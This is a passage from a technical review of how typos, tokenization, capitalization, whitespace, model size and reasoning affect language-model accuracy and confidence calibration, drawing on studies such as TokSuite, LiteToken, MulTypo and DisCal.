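A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Misspelled words produce unusual token sequences, so we should expect the hidden states to reflect them. Yadav and colleagues also looked for information about whether an answer is right, which would be more useful.

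The researchers averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each answer and trained a second classifier, which they call a readout, to predict from these averages whether the answer was right. They trained it on 200 corrupted questions with known answers and tested it on 400 others. The readout raised selective AUROC from 0.575 to 0.665 for LLaDA and from 0.628 to 0.721 for Llama 3, so the unused information is not limited to diffusion models. On clean text, the readout gave Llama 3 no significant gain.

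Labelled examples alone do not explain the gain. Yadav and colleagues also trained simpler scores on labelled examples, including one based on answer length and one based on the least certain token, and none had a selective AUROC above 0.59.

How well the readout detects wrong answers depends on the task. Across 11 tasks with corrupted questions, it raised selective AUROC by 0.08 to 0.22 on five and gave no improvement on the other six. On WinoGrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, it lowered selective AUROC by 0.07. A readout trained on GSM8K raised selective AUROC on the science questions of ARC-Challenge by only 0.02, while one trained on ARC-Challenge itself raised it by about 0.1. If the hidden states held one general signal of correctness, the readout should have transferred better, so it probably learned what right answers look like in each task.

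Yadav and colleagues also shifted the answer's hidden states in the direction that the readout associates with right answers. At the strongest setting, this lowered the probability of the model's original answer by about 0.6%, with a similar effect for right and wrong answers. When the model generated its answers again under the same kind of shift, accuracy didn't change. The experiment altered only the answer's hidden states, so it could not show how the model had processed the question, although Yadav and colleagues present it as direct confirmation of silent repair.

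### Scores for the whole question

A score for the whole question can change the ranking that selective AUROC measures, because this metric compares answers to different questions. Yadav and colleagues claim that such a score cannot improve the ranking of answers, because it is nearly the same whichever answer the model gives, but this is true only when choosing between several answers to one question.

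Suppose a wrong answer to one question has a confidence of 0.98 and a right answer to another has 0.97. If their question scores are 0.5 and 0.9, multiplying each confidence by its question score gives 0.49 for the wrong answer and 0.87 for the right one, so the right answer now ranks higher.

The noise probe failed, with a selective AUROC of 0.533, because all 400 test questions were corrupted and a score that detects corruption had little to distinguish them by. Question scores can still help when only some questions are corrupted. On an equal mixture of clean and corrupted questions, a perfect corruption detector would reach an AUROC of about 0.59 at LLaDA's accuracies, because more of the corrupted questions have wrong answers.

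A score based on the question can do better if it is trained to predict errors instead of typos. Yadav and colleagues trained a readout on LLaDA's hidden states from the question alone, before the model had written an answer, and it reached 0.647. The matching readout of the answer, trained on the same mixture of clean and corrupted questions, reached 0.720. About half of the answer readout's improvement over ordinary confidence was therefore available from the question alone.

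Garg and Beck found the same possibility in models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. Their probe predicted failures with an average AUROC of 0.78, using only the hidden state after the first layer, before the model had generated anything. Flagging the riskiest 10% of inputs caught about 26% of the failures, compared with 10% for flagging at random. The probe may work partly by detecting how heavily an input was damaged, which would be less useful when all the inputs have similar numbers of typos.

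## Tokenizers, casing and whitespace

Two models receive the same typo as different input if their tokenizers split the word differently. Capitalization and extra spaces can also change how a tokenizer splits text. Studies comparing tokenizers on corrupted text have measured accuracy, while the calibration results come from studies that changed capitalization or punctuation without comparing tokenizers.

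### How a word's pieces change

Many subword tokenizers use byte pair encoding. To build the vocabulary, a program starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that is most frequent in a large body of text, and joins it into a new piece. It repeats this until the vocabulary is full. The tokenizer then cuts new text by applying the same joins in the same order. An invented tokenizer with eight joins shows what happens to the word "doctor":

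1. o + r → or
2. t + or → tor
3. d + o → do
4. c + tor → ctor
5. do + ctor → doctor
6. c + t → ct
7. r + o → ro
8. O + R → OR

The correct word, "doctor", starts as six letters, and the first five joins turn it into a single piece. In the typo "doctro", no "o" comes directly before an "r", so "or" never forms, and neither do the longer pieces that need it. Only joins 3, 6 and 7 apply. Capitals are different characters from lowercase letters, so "DOCTOR" can use only join 8. Most tokenizers don't join pieces across a space, so a space inside the word keeps "doc" and "tor" apart.

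| Text | Pieces | Number of pieces | Number of bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | doctor | 1 | 6 |
| doctro | do, ct, ro | 3 | 6 |
| DOCTOR | D, O, C, T, OR | 5 | 6 |
| doc tor | do, c, tor | 3 | 7 |

Real vocabularies have many more pieces, but the effect is similar. In examples from *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026), the Llama-3.2 tokenizer splits "doctro" into the same three pieces, and the GPT-4o tokenizer splits it into "doct" and "ro". A misplaced space can break up two words at once. The Llama-3.2 tokenizer splits the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" (number of days) into two pieces, but it splits "güns ayısı" into four.

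A byte-level model reads each character as one or more bytes, numbers from 0 to 255, without joining characters into larger tokens. The word "doctor" is therefore always six bytes. The typo swaps two of them, and the stray space adds one. Capitals change all six, since "d" is byte 100 and "D" is byte 68. The model still has to learn that the two spellings are the same word. Its input is also much longer. The byte-level tokenizer ByT5 needs an average of 4.4 tokens per English word, compared with 1.1 to 1.8 for the subword tokenizers in *TokSuite*.

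The harm a typo does doesn't depend only on how many tokens the word is split into. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in "The number of days in a week is", six of their 14 models gave a wrong answer, even though each word has its own token.

### Fourteen models with different tokenizers

Commercial models differ in so many ways that we can learn little about their tokenizers by comparing them. Altıntaş and colleagues therefore trained 14 models with different tokenizers but the same architecture, training settings and documents, presented in the same order. Each model has about a billion parameters, not counting those for its vocabulary, and was trained on about 100 billion tokens: 40 billion of English and 15 billion each of Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. Tokens that appear in several vocabularies started training with the same embeddings in each of those models.

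The study uses the ByT5, TokenMonster, Phi-3, GPT-2, Comma, mBERT, Llama-3.2, Tekken, Qwen-3, GPT-4o, BLOOM, Aya, Gemma-2 and XGLM tokenizers. Its "GPT-4o" is a small new model with GPT-4o's tokenizer, so the results for it are not evidence about GPT-4o itself.

The researchers could not also hold the amount of text constant, because some tokenizers fit more text into a token. The ByT5 model was trained on 100 gigabytes of text and the XGLM model on 477. When they instead trained four models on equal amounts of text, they found the same pattern of robustness.

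The test has 4,941 examples based on 40 easy questions in all five languages, plus smaller sets on arithmetic and science. Native speakers wrote the altered versions. These contain typos, neighbouring-key errors, missing letters or spaces, scanning errors, wrong accents, grammatical errors, lookalike letters from other alphabets, mathematical markup and decorative Unicode characters. For each model, the study reports the share of its clean accuracy that it lost:

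$$\text{relative loss}=\frac{\text{clean accuracy}-\text{altered accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}}$$

A fall from 0.95 to 0.81, for example, is a relative loss of 0.15. The table shows seven of the tokenizers and the average of all 14. "Noise" covers typos, scanning errors, lookalike letters and spacing errors. The last column is calculated from the two before it and is approximate, because not every question has every kind of error.

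| Tokenizer | Vocabulary size | Loss, all categories | Loss, noisy English | Accuracy, clean English | Accuracy, noisy English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| ByT5 | 259 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| XGLM | 256,008 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.2 | 128,256 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
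| Aya | 255,029 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Tekken | 130,000 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Average of 14 | | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

TokenMonster lost the least on average, and Tekken lost the most. TokenMonster did so even though its vocabulary is small and comes only from English text, while the test also included four other languages. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that TokenMonster did well because it represents a word in much the same way with or without a capital letter or a space before it. Many other tokenizers have separate pieces for these variants.

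A model with a small relative loss can still be less accurate than others on corrupted text. TokenMonster's model had the lowest accuracy on clean English, and on noisy English it was still less accurate than the models with the Llama-3.2, XGLM and Tekken tokenizers. Relative loss also has to be converted to percentage points before it can be compared with a change in confidence. The average model lost 15% of its clean accuracy of 0.95, so its confidence would have to fall by about 14 percentage points to match the drop in accuracy.

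ByT5, which uses a byte-level tokenizer, had a smaller advantage in English than one might expect from its design. Its loss on typos was 0.17, slightly worse than the average of 0.15. It did better than average on English spelling mistakes such as wrong vowels (0.06 against 0.14) and on Turkish keyboard errors (0.13 against 0.24).

Differences between tokenizers on a single kind of error are unreliable. The general English set has 1,180 examples covering 42 kinds of change, about 28 per kind, so one more wrong answer lowers accuracy by 3.6 points. Keeping only questions that more than 70% of the models answered correctly probably also exaggerates the losses, because some of those answers were probably lucky. Even rewording the English questions without adding errors produced an average loss of 0.08, about half the loss from noise.

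Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that tokenizer design matters more to robustness than model size, but their figures give this only limited support. Without TokenMonster, the average losses for the tokenizers range from 0.22 to 0.27. Model size made almost as large a difference with the Llama-3.2 tokenizer, where the loss was 0.26 for the model with 1 billion parameters and 0.22 for the one with 7 billion. The tokenizers also differ in vocabulary size, training text and treatment of spaces, so it's unclear from the study which feature helps.

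### Words built from bytes

A model can read bytes without running its largest and slowest part on every byte. *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (Neitemeier, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2025) splits text into words at spaces. A small network turns the bytes of each word into one list of numbers. The main network reads these lists and predicts the list for the next word, which a second small network spells out byte by byte. CharacterBERT built word representations from characters in 2020, but it doesn't generate text.

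In this design, "doctor" and "doctro" each reach the main network as one unit, and the first network can learn to give them similar representations. This is harder with a subword tokenizer, which keeps "doctor" as a single piece but splits "doctro" into several unrelated ones.

The researchers trained this design and an ordinary subword model on the same text at three sizes, matching the computation needed per document. They changed the prompts of multiple-choice tests by shuffling, replacing or deleting 10% of the characters in each word, or by putting everything in capitals. The hierarchical model lost less accuracy with every kind of change, and with capitals the subword model's accuracy fell three times as far.

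Capitals can mislead a subword model. In one of their examples, the hierarchical model completed "THE QUICK BROWN FOX" with a version of the familiar sentence, while the subword model continued with "by John Updike".

The threefold difference comes from difficult tests. At the largest size, the hierarchical model averaged about 41% on the four clean tests and the subword model about 43%. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so the models could lose only about 16 and 18 points before they were guessing, and the threefold difference may be between two small drops. Neitemeier and colleagues did not measure confidence.

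They didn't test stray spaces either, and these could be a weak point. The hierarchical model treats "doc tor" as two words and "thedoctor" as one, so its main network receives the wrong number of units.

### Removing rarely used pieces

Byte pair encoding leaves some pieces in the vocabulary that the tokenizer hardly ever uses. For instance, the algorithm may have to form "includ" before it can form "include". Once "include", "including" and "includes" have their own pieces, "includ" seldom appears alone, so the model gets little training on it. A typo can make the tokenizer use such a piece. If "assembly" is misspelled as "asssembly", a tokenizer may split it into "ass" and the rare piece "sembly".

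Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LiteToken*, remove these leftovers from an existing tokenizer without retraining the model. They look for two signs in a large collection of English web text. The first is that a piece rarely appears by itself compared with how often it is part of a longer piece. If *F*<sub>1</sub> is the number of times it appears alone and *F*<sub>2</sub> the number of times the longer pieces built from it appear, the score is

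$$R=\frac{F_1}{F_1+F_2}$$

The second sign is that the piece nearly always has the same neighbours on at least one side. This requirement keeps useful pieces such as "re", which can precede many different endings, from being removed. Together, the two tests marked between 4% and 10% of the English pieces in six widely used vocabularies for removal.

When the original tokenizer produces a marked piece, the new procedure splits it into smaller parts and tries to rejoin them without marked pieces. For example, it splits "corruptions" into "corruption" and "s" instead of "cor" and "ruptions".

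To test robustness, the researchers placed one error in each of 10,000 questions and scored the answers by F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. Removing the pieces reduced the loss in F1 from 1.78 to 0.82 points for Qwen-3-8B and from 0.98 to 0.29 for Qwen-3-32B.

Part of that improvement comes from lower scores on clean questions. Each clean score is the score on corrupted questions plus the loss.

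| Model | Tokenizer | Clean F1 | Corrupted F1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | Original | 81.44 | 79.66 | 1.78 |
| Qwen-3-8B | LiteToken | 80.98 | 80.16 | 0.82 |
| Qwen-3-32B | Original | 84.10 | 83.12 | 0.98 |
| Qwen-3-32B | LiteToken | 83.59 | 83.30 | 0.29 |

On corrupted questions, the gain was 0.50 points for the smaller model and 0.18 for the larger one. The rest of the reduction in the gap between clean and corrupted questions came from worse performance on clean ones. Sun and colleagues also designed every error to produce one of the pieces they remove, so the benefit would probably be smaller for ordinary typos.

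They did not measure calibration, but one result bears on token confidence. When Qwen-3-8B continued ordinary web text, its perplexity was 1.614 with the original tokenizer and 1.615 with the reduced one. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that mean was 0.62 in both cases. On clean text at least, removing the pieces hardly changed the probabilities the model gave its own words.

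### Capital letters and punctuation

Removing capitals seems to do less harm than adding them. In *TokSuite*, the average relative loss was 0.07 on lower-case English questions and 0.14 on capitalised ones. The model with TokenMonster's tokenizer lost almost nothing on either, while the one with XGLM's lost 0.32 on capitalised text.

The calibration results are similar. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* converted all text to lowercase and removed punctuation at the same time. This changed expected calibration error (ECE) by no more than 0.05 across all the decision models and datasets. The table gives the results for the smallest model. In the triage dataset, the model reads artificial notes about emergency patients and judges how urgently each patient needs care.

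| Dataset | Type of question | Change in accuracy | Change in ECE | 95% interval for the change in ECE | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Multiple choice | −0.007 | +0.023 | −0.02 to 0.05 | 1% |
| e-SNLI | Yes or no | 0.000 | +0.014 | −0.02 to 0.05 | 1% |
| HANS | Multiple choice | −0.007 | −0.009 | −0.04 to 0.05 | 2% |
| HANS | Yes or no | −0.007 | −0.012 | −0.04 to 0.02 | 2% |
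| Triage | Multiple choice | +0.027 | −0.032 | −0.06 to 0.01 | 9% |
| Triage | Yes or no | −0.020 | −0.001 | −0.04 to 0.02 | 5% |

Accuracy barely changed, unlike with heavy typos. The results suggest that lower-case text without punctuation is fairly harmless for these models, but accuracy was so stable that they don't show whether confidence would fall if accuracy did.

Some individual answers changed even though the averages were stable. On the multiple-choice triage questions, 9% of the answers changed, while accuracy rose by less than 3 points. The two changes to the text always occurred together, so the effect of punctuation alone is unknown. All the decision models come from the Qwen3.5 family, so the results don't show whether another tokenizer would make a difference.

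Text entirely in capitals is a harder test, and it raised the calibration error of both model versions in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*. This is consistent with the tokenizer studies, where capitals caused larger accuracy losses, though the models and tasks differ.

### Spaces and line breaks

The effect of extra whitespace depends on what the tokenizer does with it. The *TokSuite* tokenizers fall into these groups:

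| Treatment of whitespace | Tokenizers | Effect of an extra space or line break |
|---|---|---|
| Replace any run of spaces, tabs and line breaks with one space | mBERT, XGLM | None, if there was already a space |
| Give every whitespace character its own piece | GPT-2 | One more piece for each character |
| Have ready-made pieces for runs of various lengths | Phi-3, Gemma-2 | A different whitespace piece |
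| Learn pieces for whitespace from text | TokenMonster, Comma, Llama-3.2, Tekken, Qwen-3, GPT-4o, BLOOM, Aya | Depends on the vocabulary |
| Read whitespace as bytes | ByT5 | One more byte for each ordinary space or line break |

The mBERT and XGLM tokenizers turn a double space and a single space into the same input, so the model's answer and confidence must also be the same, apart from any randomness in generation. The drawback is that the tokenizers also discard indentation in program code and the layout of tables.

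A space inside a word is more serious because it changes where the word begins and ends. In *TokSuite*, removing spaces from English questions caused an average relative accuracy loss of 0.17, while text in the "spaced" style caused a loss of 0.64. With a clean accuracy of 0.95, the larger loss would leave about 0.34, not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. The byte-level tokenizer didn't help, with a loss of 0.69.

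Invisible zero-width characters, which sometimes enter text through copying and pasting, can also separate letters. They led to a loss of 0.24 in Farsi but had almost no average effect in Chinese. Farsi uses some of these characters to control how letters join, so misplaced ones may be more confusing there.

Altıntaş and colleagues asked 14 models what the unit "m^3" measures. All 14 answered correctly when it was in plain text, eight when it had dollar signs around it, and two when it also had braces around the 3. Adding spaces inside the braces left the number at two. The drop therefore came from the dollar signs and braces, and the example doesn't support their claim that even trivial spacing differences in mathematical notation can be disastrous.

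Cleaning up characters before tokenization can prevent some of these problems. XGLM's tokenizer converts decorative letters to ordinary ones, and the model had a loss of only 0.11 on decorative Unicode text, compared with an average of 0.53. But the same conversion turns "5²" into "52", which could change the right answer in a mathematics test.

None of these whitespace experiments recorded confidence, so they don't reveal whether a model becomes less certain when spaces are missing or misplaced.

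### Comparing confidence across tokenizers

The *TokSuite* models would suit a study of confidence because they are public and differ mainly in their tokenizers, but the original test is too small. With 40 questions and ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model could have an expected ECE of about 0.16. *TokSuite* also tests the models on ARC-Easy, a collection of school science questions. Its test set has more than 2,000 questions, which would reduce this figure to about 0.02.

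The experiment could work as follows:

1. Make versions of every question with typos, with capitals, with spaces inside words, and with extra spaces and line breaks between words. Give all 14 models exactly the same text, and leave the answer options clean.
2. For each option *k*, calculate the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its text, and divide by the option's length in bytes. Call this score *s<sub>k</sub>*. *TokSuite* chooses answers by the same score.
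3. Convert the scores into confidence with

$$c=\max_k\frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

4. Fit the temperature *τ* for each model on separate clean questions, then keep it fixed. The models should then start out with similar calibration, which makes their changes easier to compare.
5. Compare the falls in accuracy and average confidence, along with overconfidence, ECE and selective AUROC, using matched pairs.

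To separate the effect of unfamiliar pieces from that of wrong letters, the researchers could add a condition that keeps the spelling correct but forces the tokenizer to split words into unusual pieces, such as "do", "ct" and "or" for "doctor". If confidence fell as much as it does with typos, the unfamiliar pieces would be enough to explain the fall.

Typos that form another common word would help test whether unfamiliar tokens make a model less certain. "Weak" in place of "week", for example, gives the model a familiar token and no unusual sequence within the word. If unfamiliar tokens do lower confidence, it should fall least on these typos, even when they cause a wrong answer.

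## Model size, instruction tuning and reasoning

Larger models usually lose a smaller share of their accuracy to typos than smaller models of the same family, but there is little evidence that their confidence adjusts any better. The two are easy to confuse, because a model that loses less accuracy also has less to adjust for. If *r* is the fall in confidence divided by the fall in accuracy, and *a*<sub>0</sub> and *a*<sub>k</sub> are the accuracies on clean and corrupted text, then

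$$\text{rise in overconfidence}=(1-r)(a_0-a_k)$$

Suppose *r* is 0.1 for two models, so confidence falls by only a tenth as much as accuracy. If typos lower accuracy by 20 points in the smaller model and 5 in the larger, overconfidence rises by 18 points in the smaller model and 4.5 in the larger. The larger model stays better calibrated, even though its confidence adjusts just as poorly to the loss of accuracy.

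### Accuracy by size

In the MulTypo study, Zhao and colleagues added keyboard typos to five tasks: sentence inference, reading comprehension, exam questions, school mathematics and translation. They compared three model sizes in each of three open model families, ranging from 1 to 13 billion parameters. The table gives the average scores of the instruction-tuned versions, which were trained further to follow requests. The paper reports the score with typos and the share lost, and the other two columns are calculated from those.

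| Model | Clean score | Score with 10% typos | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1B | 23.8 | 21.5 | 2.4 | 9.9% |
| Gemma 4B | 51.4 | 48.5 | 2.9 | 5.7% |
| Gemma 12B | 61.4 | 59.1 | 2.3 | 3.7% |
| OLMo 1B | 18.0 | 16.3 | 1.7 | 9.5% |
| OLMo 7B | 31.7 | 29.2 | 2.5 | 7.9% |
| OLMo 13B | 38.5 | 36.8 | 1.7 | 4.3% |
| Qwen 1.7B | 29.5 | 27.9 | 1.7 | 5.7% |
| Qwen 4B | 48.5 | 44.5 | 4.0 | 8.2% |
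| Qwen 8B | 50.0 | 47.2 | 2.9 | 5.7% |

The relative loss falls steadily with size for Gemma and OLMo, but not for Qwen. In absolute terms, however, the middle size lost the most points in every family, and Qwen 8B lost more than Qwen 1.7B. This may be why the paper concludes both that larger models are more robust, which fits the relative losses, and that size does not guarantee robustness, which fits the absolute losses.

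Typos also had little room to lower the smallest models' scores. Three of the five tasks have a fixed list of answers, so guessing would score about 17 points if all five count equally. OLMo 1B scored only 18 on clean text. Subtracting 17 from each clean score shows roughly how many points a model could lose, though a model that answers in the wrong format can score below guessing. Typos removed about 33% of those points for Gemma 1B and about 5% for Gemma 12B. The Qwen models lost about 13%, 12% and 9%, from smallest to largest. In all three families, the larger models do better on this measure.

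Calibration depends on the number of points lost. If the tasks scored by accuracy lost about as many points as the average task, Gemma 1B and Gemma 12B would both have to lower their average confidence on those tasks by about 2 points to stay calibrated. Zhao and colleagues did not measure whether the models' confidence falls by that much.

Robustness to typos can vary far more between models of about the same size than between different sizes in one family. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on sorting short requests by what the user wants. With typos, accuracy fell by 1.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 6.9 for Llama-3.1-8B, 11.7 for Qwen2-7B and 25.9 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Qwen2-7B had the highest accuracy on clean requests, so accuracy on clean requests did not predict robustness. Each model was tested on 500 requests with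 a single random set of typos, which makes the 1.3-point drop uncertain by a point or two but can't explain the large differences between models. The DeepSeek model is the same one that lost 27 points on misspelled school mathematics with almost no fall in confidence.

*LANTERN* (2026) also found no clear link between size and robustness to typos. On a hard set of exam questions, two versions of the small Gemma-2-2B scored higher with typos than without. The paper suggests that training data quality matters more than size, which is plausible, but the lack of a correlation with size isn't evidence for any particular alternative. Neither study measured confidence.

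### Arithmetic and inference

Zhao and colleagues found that typos hurt models' performance more on school mathematics than on sentence inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The Qwen models' inference score hardly changed at a 10% typo rate. Their mathematics score fell from about 40 on clean text to about 27 at a 70% typo rate.

The difference is smaller in the paper's detailed results for one model, Gemma 4B, which cover four languages. These results start at 10% typos and don't include a score on clean text. The last column subtracts the score that guessing would give, which is a third for inference, a quarter for the two other multiple-choice tasks and zero for mathematics.

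| Task | 10% typos | 70% typos | Points lost | Share lost | Share of the score above guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference | 55.8 | 43.2 | 12.6 | 23% | 56% |
| Reading comprehension | 76.6 | 61.9 | 14.7 | 19% | 29% |
| Exam questions | 43.4 | 31.3 | 12.2 | 28% | 66% |
| School mathematics | 53.8 | 38.8 | 15.0 | 28% | 28% |

Mathematics lost the most points. But a model that understood nothing would still get about a third of the inference questions right by guessing, which limits how far the inference score can fall. When scores are corrected for guessing, this model's proportional loss from heavy typos is twice as large in inference as in mathematics. The finding that inference is robust is therefore most reliable for light typos.

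The accuracy floor set by guessing also affects calibration, since ECE can improve as accuracy nears that floor, as it did for BERT at the heaviest noise. In mathematics, accuracy can fall to zero, so the gap between confidence and accuracy can grow much larger if confidence stays high.

Larger models again held up better on harder problems when Zhao and colleagues tested three Qwen models on 60 competition problems in each of five languages. With 60 problems, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is more than 6 points, so small differences in a single language are weak evidence.

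### Instruction tuning

Each of the nine models also has a base version, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Instruction tuning raised scores on clean text, but in many cases the tuned model lost at least as many points to typos as its base version. With 40% typos, the tuned Gemma models fell from about 48 to 33 on school mathematics.

That is a loss of 15 points, or 31%. A base model that fell from 20 to 14 would lose only 6 points but almost the same share. A larger absolute loss may therefore mean only that the tuned model could already solve more problems. Zhao and colleagues compare the two kinds of model in graphs of absolute scores, which show that tuning does not remove the problem but are weaker evidence that it makes models more fragile.

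Increasing the number of worked examples in the prompt from zero to three raised the scores of the Gemma and Qwen models, but the gap between clean and misspelled questions stayed nearly the same.

Whether instruction tuning changes calibration on misspelled text is unknown, because none of these experiments recorded confidence for both a base model and its tuned version. This would be easy to test on the three tasks with fixed answers, since the nine pairs are public. A researcher could save the probability of each option and calculate *r* for both models in each pair.

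### Accuracy and calibration in the same models

*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* measured accuracy and calibration across model sizes, using 3,360 French questions from seven tasks. In the heavily altered version, a question lost apostrophes in about 5% of its words, lost accents in about 10%, or had keyboard typos in about 10%. Confidence was the probability of the chosen option, based on the average log-probability of each option's tokens.

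| Model | Accuracy, clean | Points of accuracy lost | ECE, clean → heavily altered | Rise in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0% | 1.8 | 0.047 → 0.056 | 0.018 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.4% | 1.3 | 0.065 → 0.060 | 0.009 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.7% | 0.7 | 0.038 → 0.046 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.4% | 1.3 | 0.240 → 0.242 | 0.011 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 75.9% | 1.2 | 0.164 → 0.168 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 78.7% | 0.6 | 0.164 → 0.166 | 0.011 |

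Within each family, the larger models lost less accuracy, but the changes in their probabilities showed no such trend with size. Qwen3-32B lost about half as much accuracy as Qwen3-14B, but its Brier score worsened more, and its ECE rose while the 14B model's fell. All the changes were small. The rise in Brier score was statistically significant for all three Qwen models but for none of the Gemma models. The loss of accuracy was significant only for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B.

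Model family affected calibration much more than size or noise did. Gemma-3-27B was more accurate than Qwen3-8B on clean text, but its ECE was more than three times as high.

If the Gemma models were overconfident in every bin, which is likely with calibration errors this large, their average confidence was accuracy plus ECE. The ratio *r* is then 0.82 for the 4B model, 0.70 for the 12B and 0.69 for the 27B. These ratios are unstable because accuracy changed by only about a point, but they are far above the 0.02 for DeepSeek 7B on school mathematics. This fits the idea that confidence follows accuracy better when a model scores fixed options than when it writes out a solution. There is no sign here that confidence follows accuracy better in larger models.

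### Typed decision models

Typed decision models take a text, a question and a fixed list of answers, and return a probability for each answer in one step, without generating text. Companies use them for quick decisions, such as where to send a request or how urgent a case is.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* tested five System 1 models, all fine-tuned from the Qwen3.5 family. Its typo test altered 20% of the longer words in e-SNLI, a sentence inference benchmark, and counted how many answers changed. The table also shows the same models' calibration on clean text, including HANS, a benchmark designed to catch models that rely on overlapping words.

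| Model | e-SNLI answers changed by typos | ECE, clean e-SNLI | Accuracy, clean HANS | ECE, clean HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tev1-0.8B | 17% | 0.037 | 66.3% | 0.213 |
| Tev1-4B | 8.3% | 0.029 | 93.3% | 0.030 |
| Nimble-9B | 5.0% | 0.024 | 89.3% | 0.087 |
| Clef-Flash-9B | 8.3% | 0.069 | 92.3% | 0.075 |

The smallest model was clearly the least stable. Above 4 billion parameters, the effect of size is hard to see, because one 9B model changed as many answers as the 4B model. The two 9B models differ mainly in how their developers trained them, so training may matter as much as size in this range. The difference between 8.3% and 5.0% could also be random, even with 300 questions. The smallest model answered 150 questions, and the larger models must have answered a different number, because neither percentage is possible with 150.

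Typos changed 17% of the smallest model's answers but lowered its accuracy by only 10 points, so some changes replaced one wrong answer with another or corrected a mistake. The rise of 0.030 in its expected calibration error (ECE) could be due to chance, since the interval includes zero.

The smallest model's miscalibration on clean HANS questions was much larger than any effect of typos. Its clean ECE there was 0.213, and 20% typos added at most 0.069. The paper extends this conclusion to every model size, but that is less convincing for Tev1-4B, whose clean ECE on HANS was only 0.030. The paper gives detailed changes in ECE under typos only for the smallest model, and the stability of the larger models' answers doesn't show that their calibration is also stable.

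Calibration on clean text did not improve steadily with size either. On HANS, both 9B models had a higher ECE than the 4B model, while the 27B model had an ECE of 0.032. On artificial notes about emergency patients, the 27B model got every answer right but was underconfident, with an ECE of 0.091.

These results are compatible with MulTypo's conclusion that size does not guarantee robustness. The decision models answered short inference questions, a type of task on which Zhao and colleagues also found light typos fairly harmless. MulTypo's averages include mathematics and translation, where a misread word can spoil a whole solution or sentence. The studies also use different measures. A larger model may have a wider margin between its first and second choices, so typos reverse fewer of its decisions, while it still loses a few points of accuracy on harder tasks. Both studies found smaller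 relative harm in most of the larger models, but Zhao and colleagues warn that the harm does not disappear.

### Competition mathematics from 7B to 32B

In the *DisCal* study, Zhang and colleagues tested three sizes of the same DeepSeek reasoning model on AIME competition problems with errors in 30% of the words. They also tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which lacks the DeepSeek models' extra training on reasoning. All figures are for uncorrected answer-token confidence.

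| Model | ECE | Selective AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.472 | 0.685 |
| DeepSeek 14B | 0.456 | 0.618 |
| DeepSeek 32B | 0.423 | 0.671 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.771 | 0.666 |

ECE falls slightly with size in the DeepSeek models, but this may have nothing to do with typos. Larger models solve more competition problems, so if all three are almost equally confident, the more accurate ones will have a lower ECE on clean text too.

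Without clean results, these figures don't show whether typos harmed calibration more in the smaller or the larger model. If ECE on the clean problems was 0.45 for the 7B model and 0.25 for the 32B, typos would have raised it by 0.02 in the smaller model and 0.17 in the larger. If the clean values were 0.30 and 0.35, the smaller model would have had the larger rise, 0.17 against 0.07.

The two 32B models show how much accuracy alone can change ECE. The DeepSeek model's confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones (the two models have nearly the same selective AUROC), but the instruction-tuned model's ECE is almost twice as high. Training on long solutions probably helps the DeepSeek model solve more of the problems, which narrows the gap between its confidence and its accuracy.

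### Reasoning and frontier models

The best available test suggests that reasoning before answering doesn't reliably help a model handle misspellings, although it gives the model a chance to detect them and infer what the writer meant. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered one character in 10% of the words in four benchmarks, covering reading comprehension, everyday reasoning, sentence completion and school mathematics. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 once with reasoning off and once with it set to high.

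| Model | Accuracy, clean | Points lost, neighbouring keys | Points lost, swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 90.8% | 9.3 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5% | 14.7 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 13.7 | 16.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4% | 12.4 | 17.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 14.6 | 15.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.8% | 11.2 | 12.9 |

GPT-5.4 was about as accurate on clean text with reasoning as without it, but reasoning made it lose over one and a half times as many points to neighbouring-key errors. This was the largest loss to these errors of any model in the comparison. Without reasoning, it lost slightly more to them than GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The frontier models handled swapped letters better than the small models did.

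Size also helped on school mathematics, where swapped letters lowered a 70B model's score by 13 points and those of the four smaller open models by between 20 and 28. But numeric tokens were a dominant factor in the failures on this benchmark. If the errors altered some of the numbers, careful reasoning from the altered numbers would be marked wrong against the original answers, which might explain part of GPT-5.4's larger loss with reasoning.

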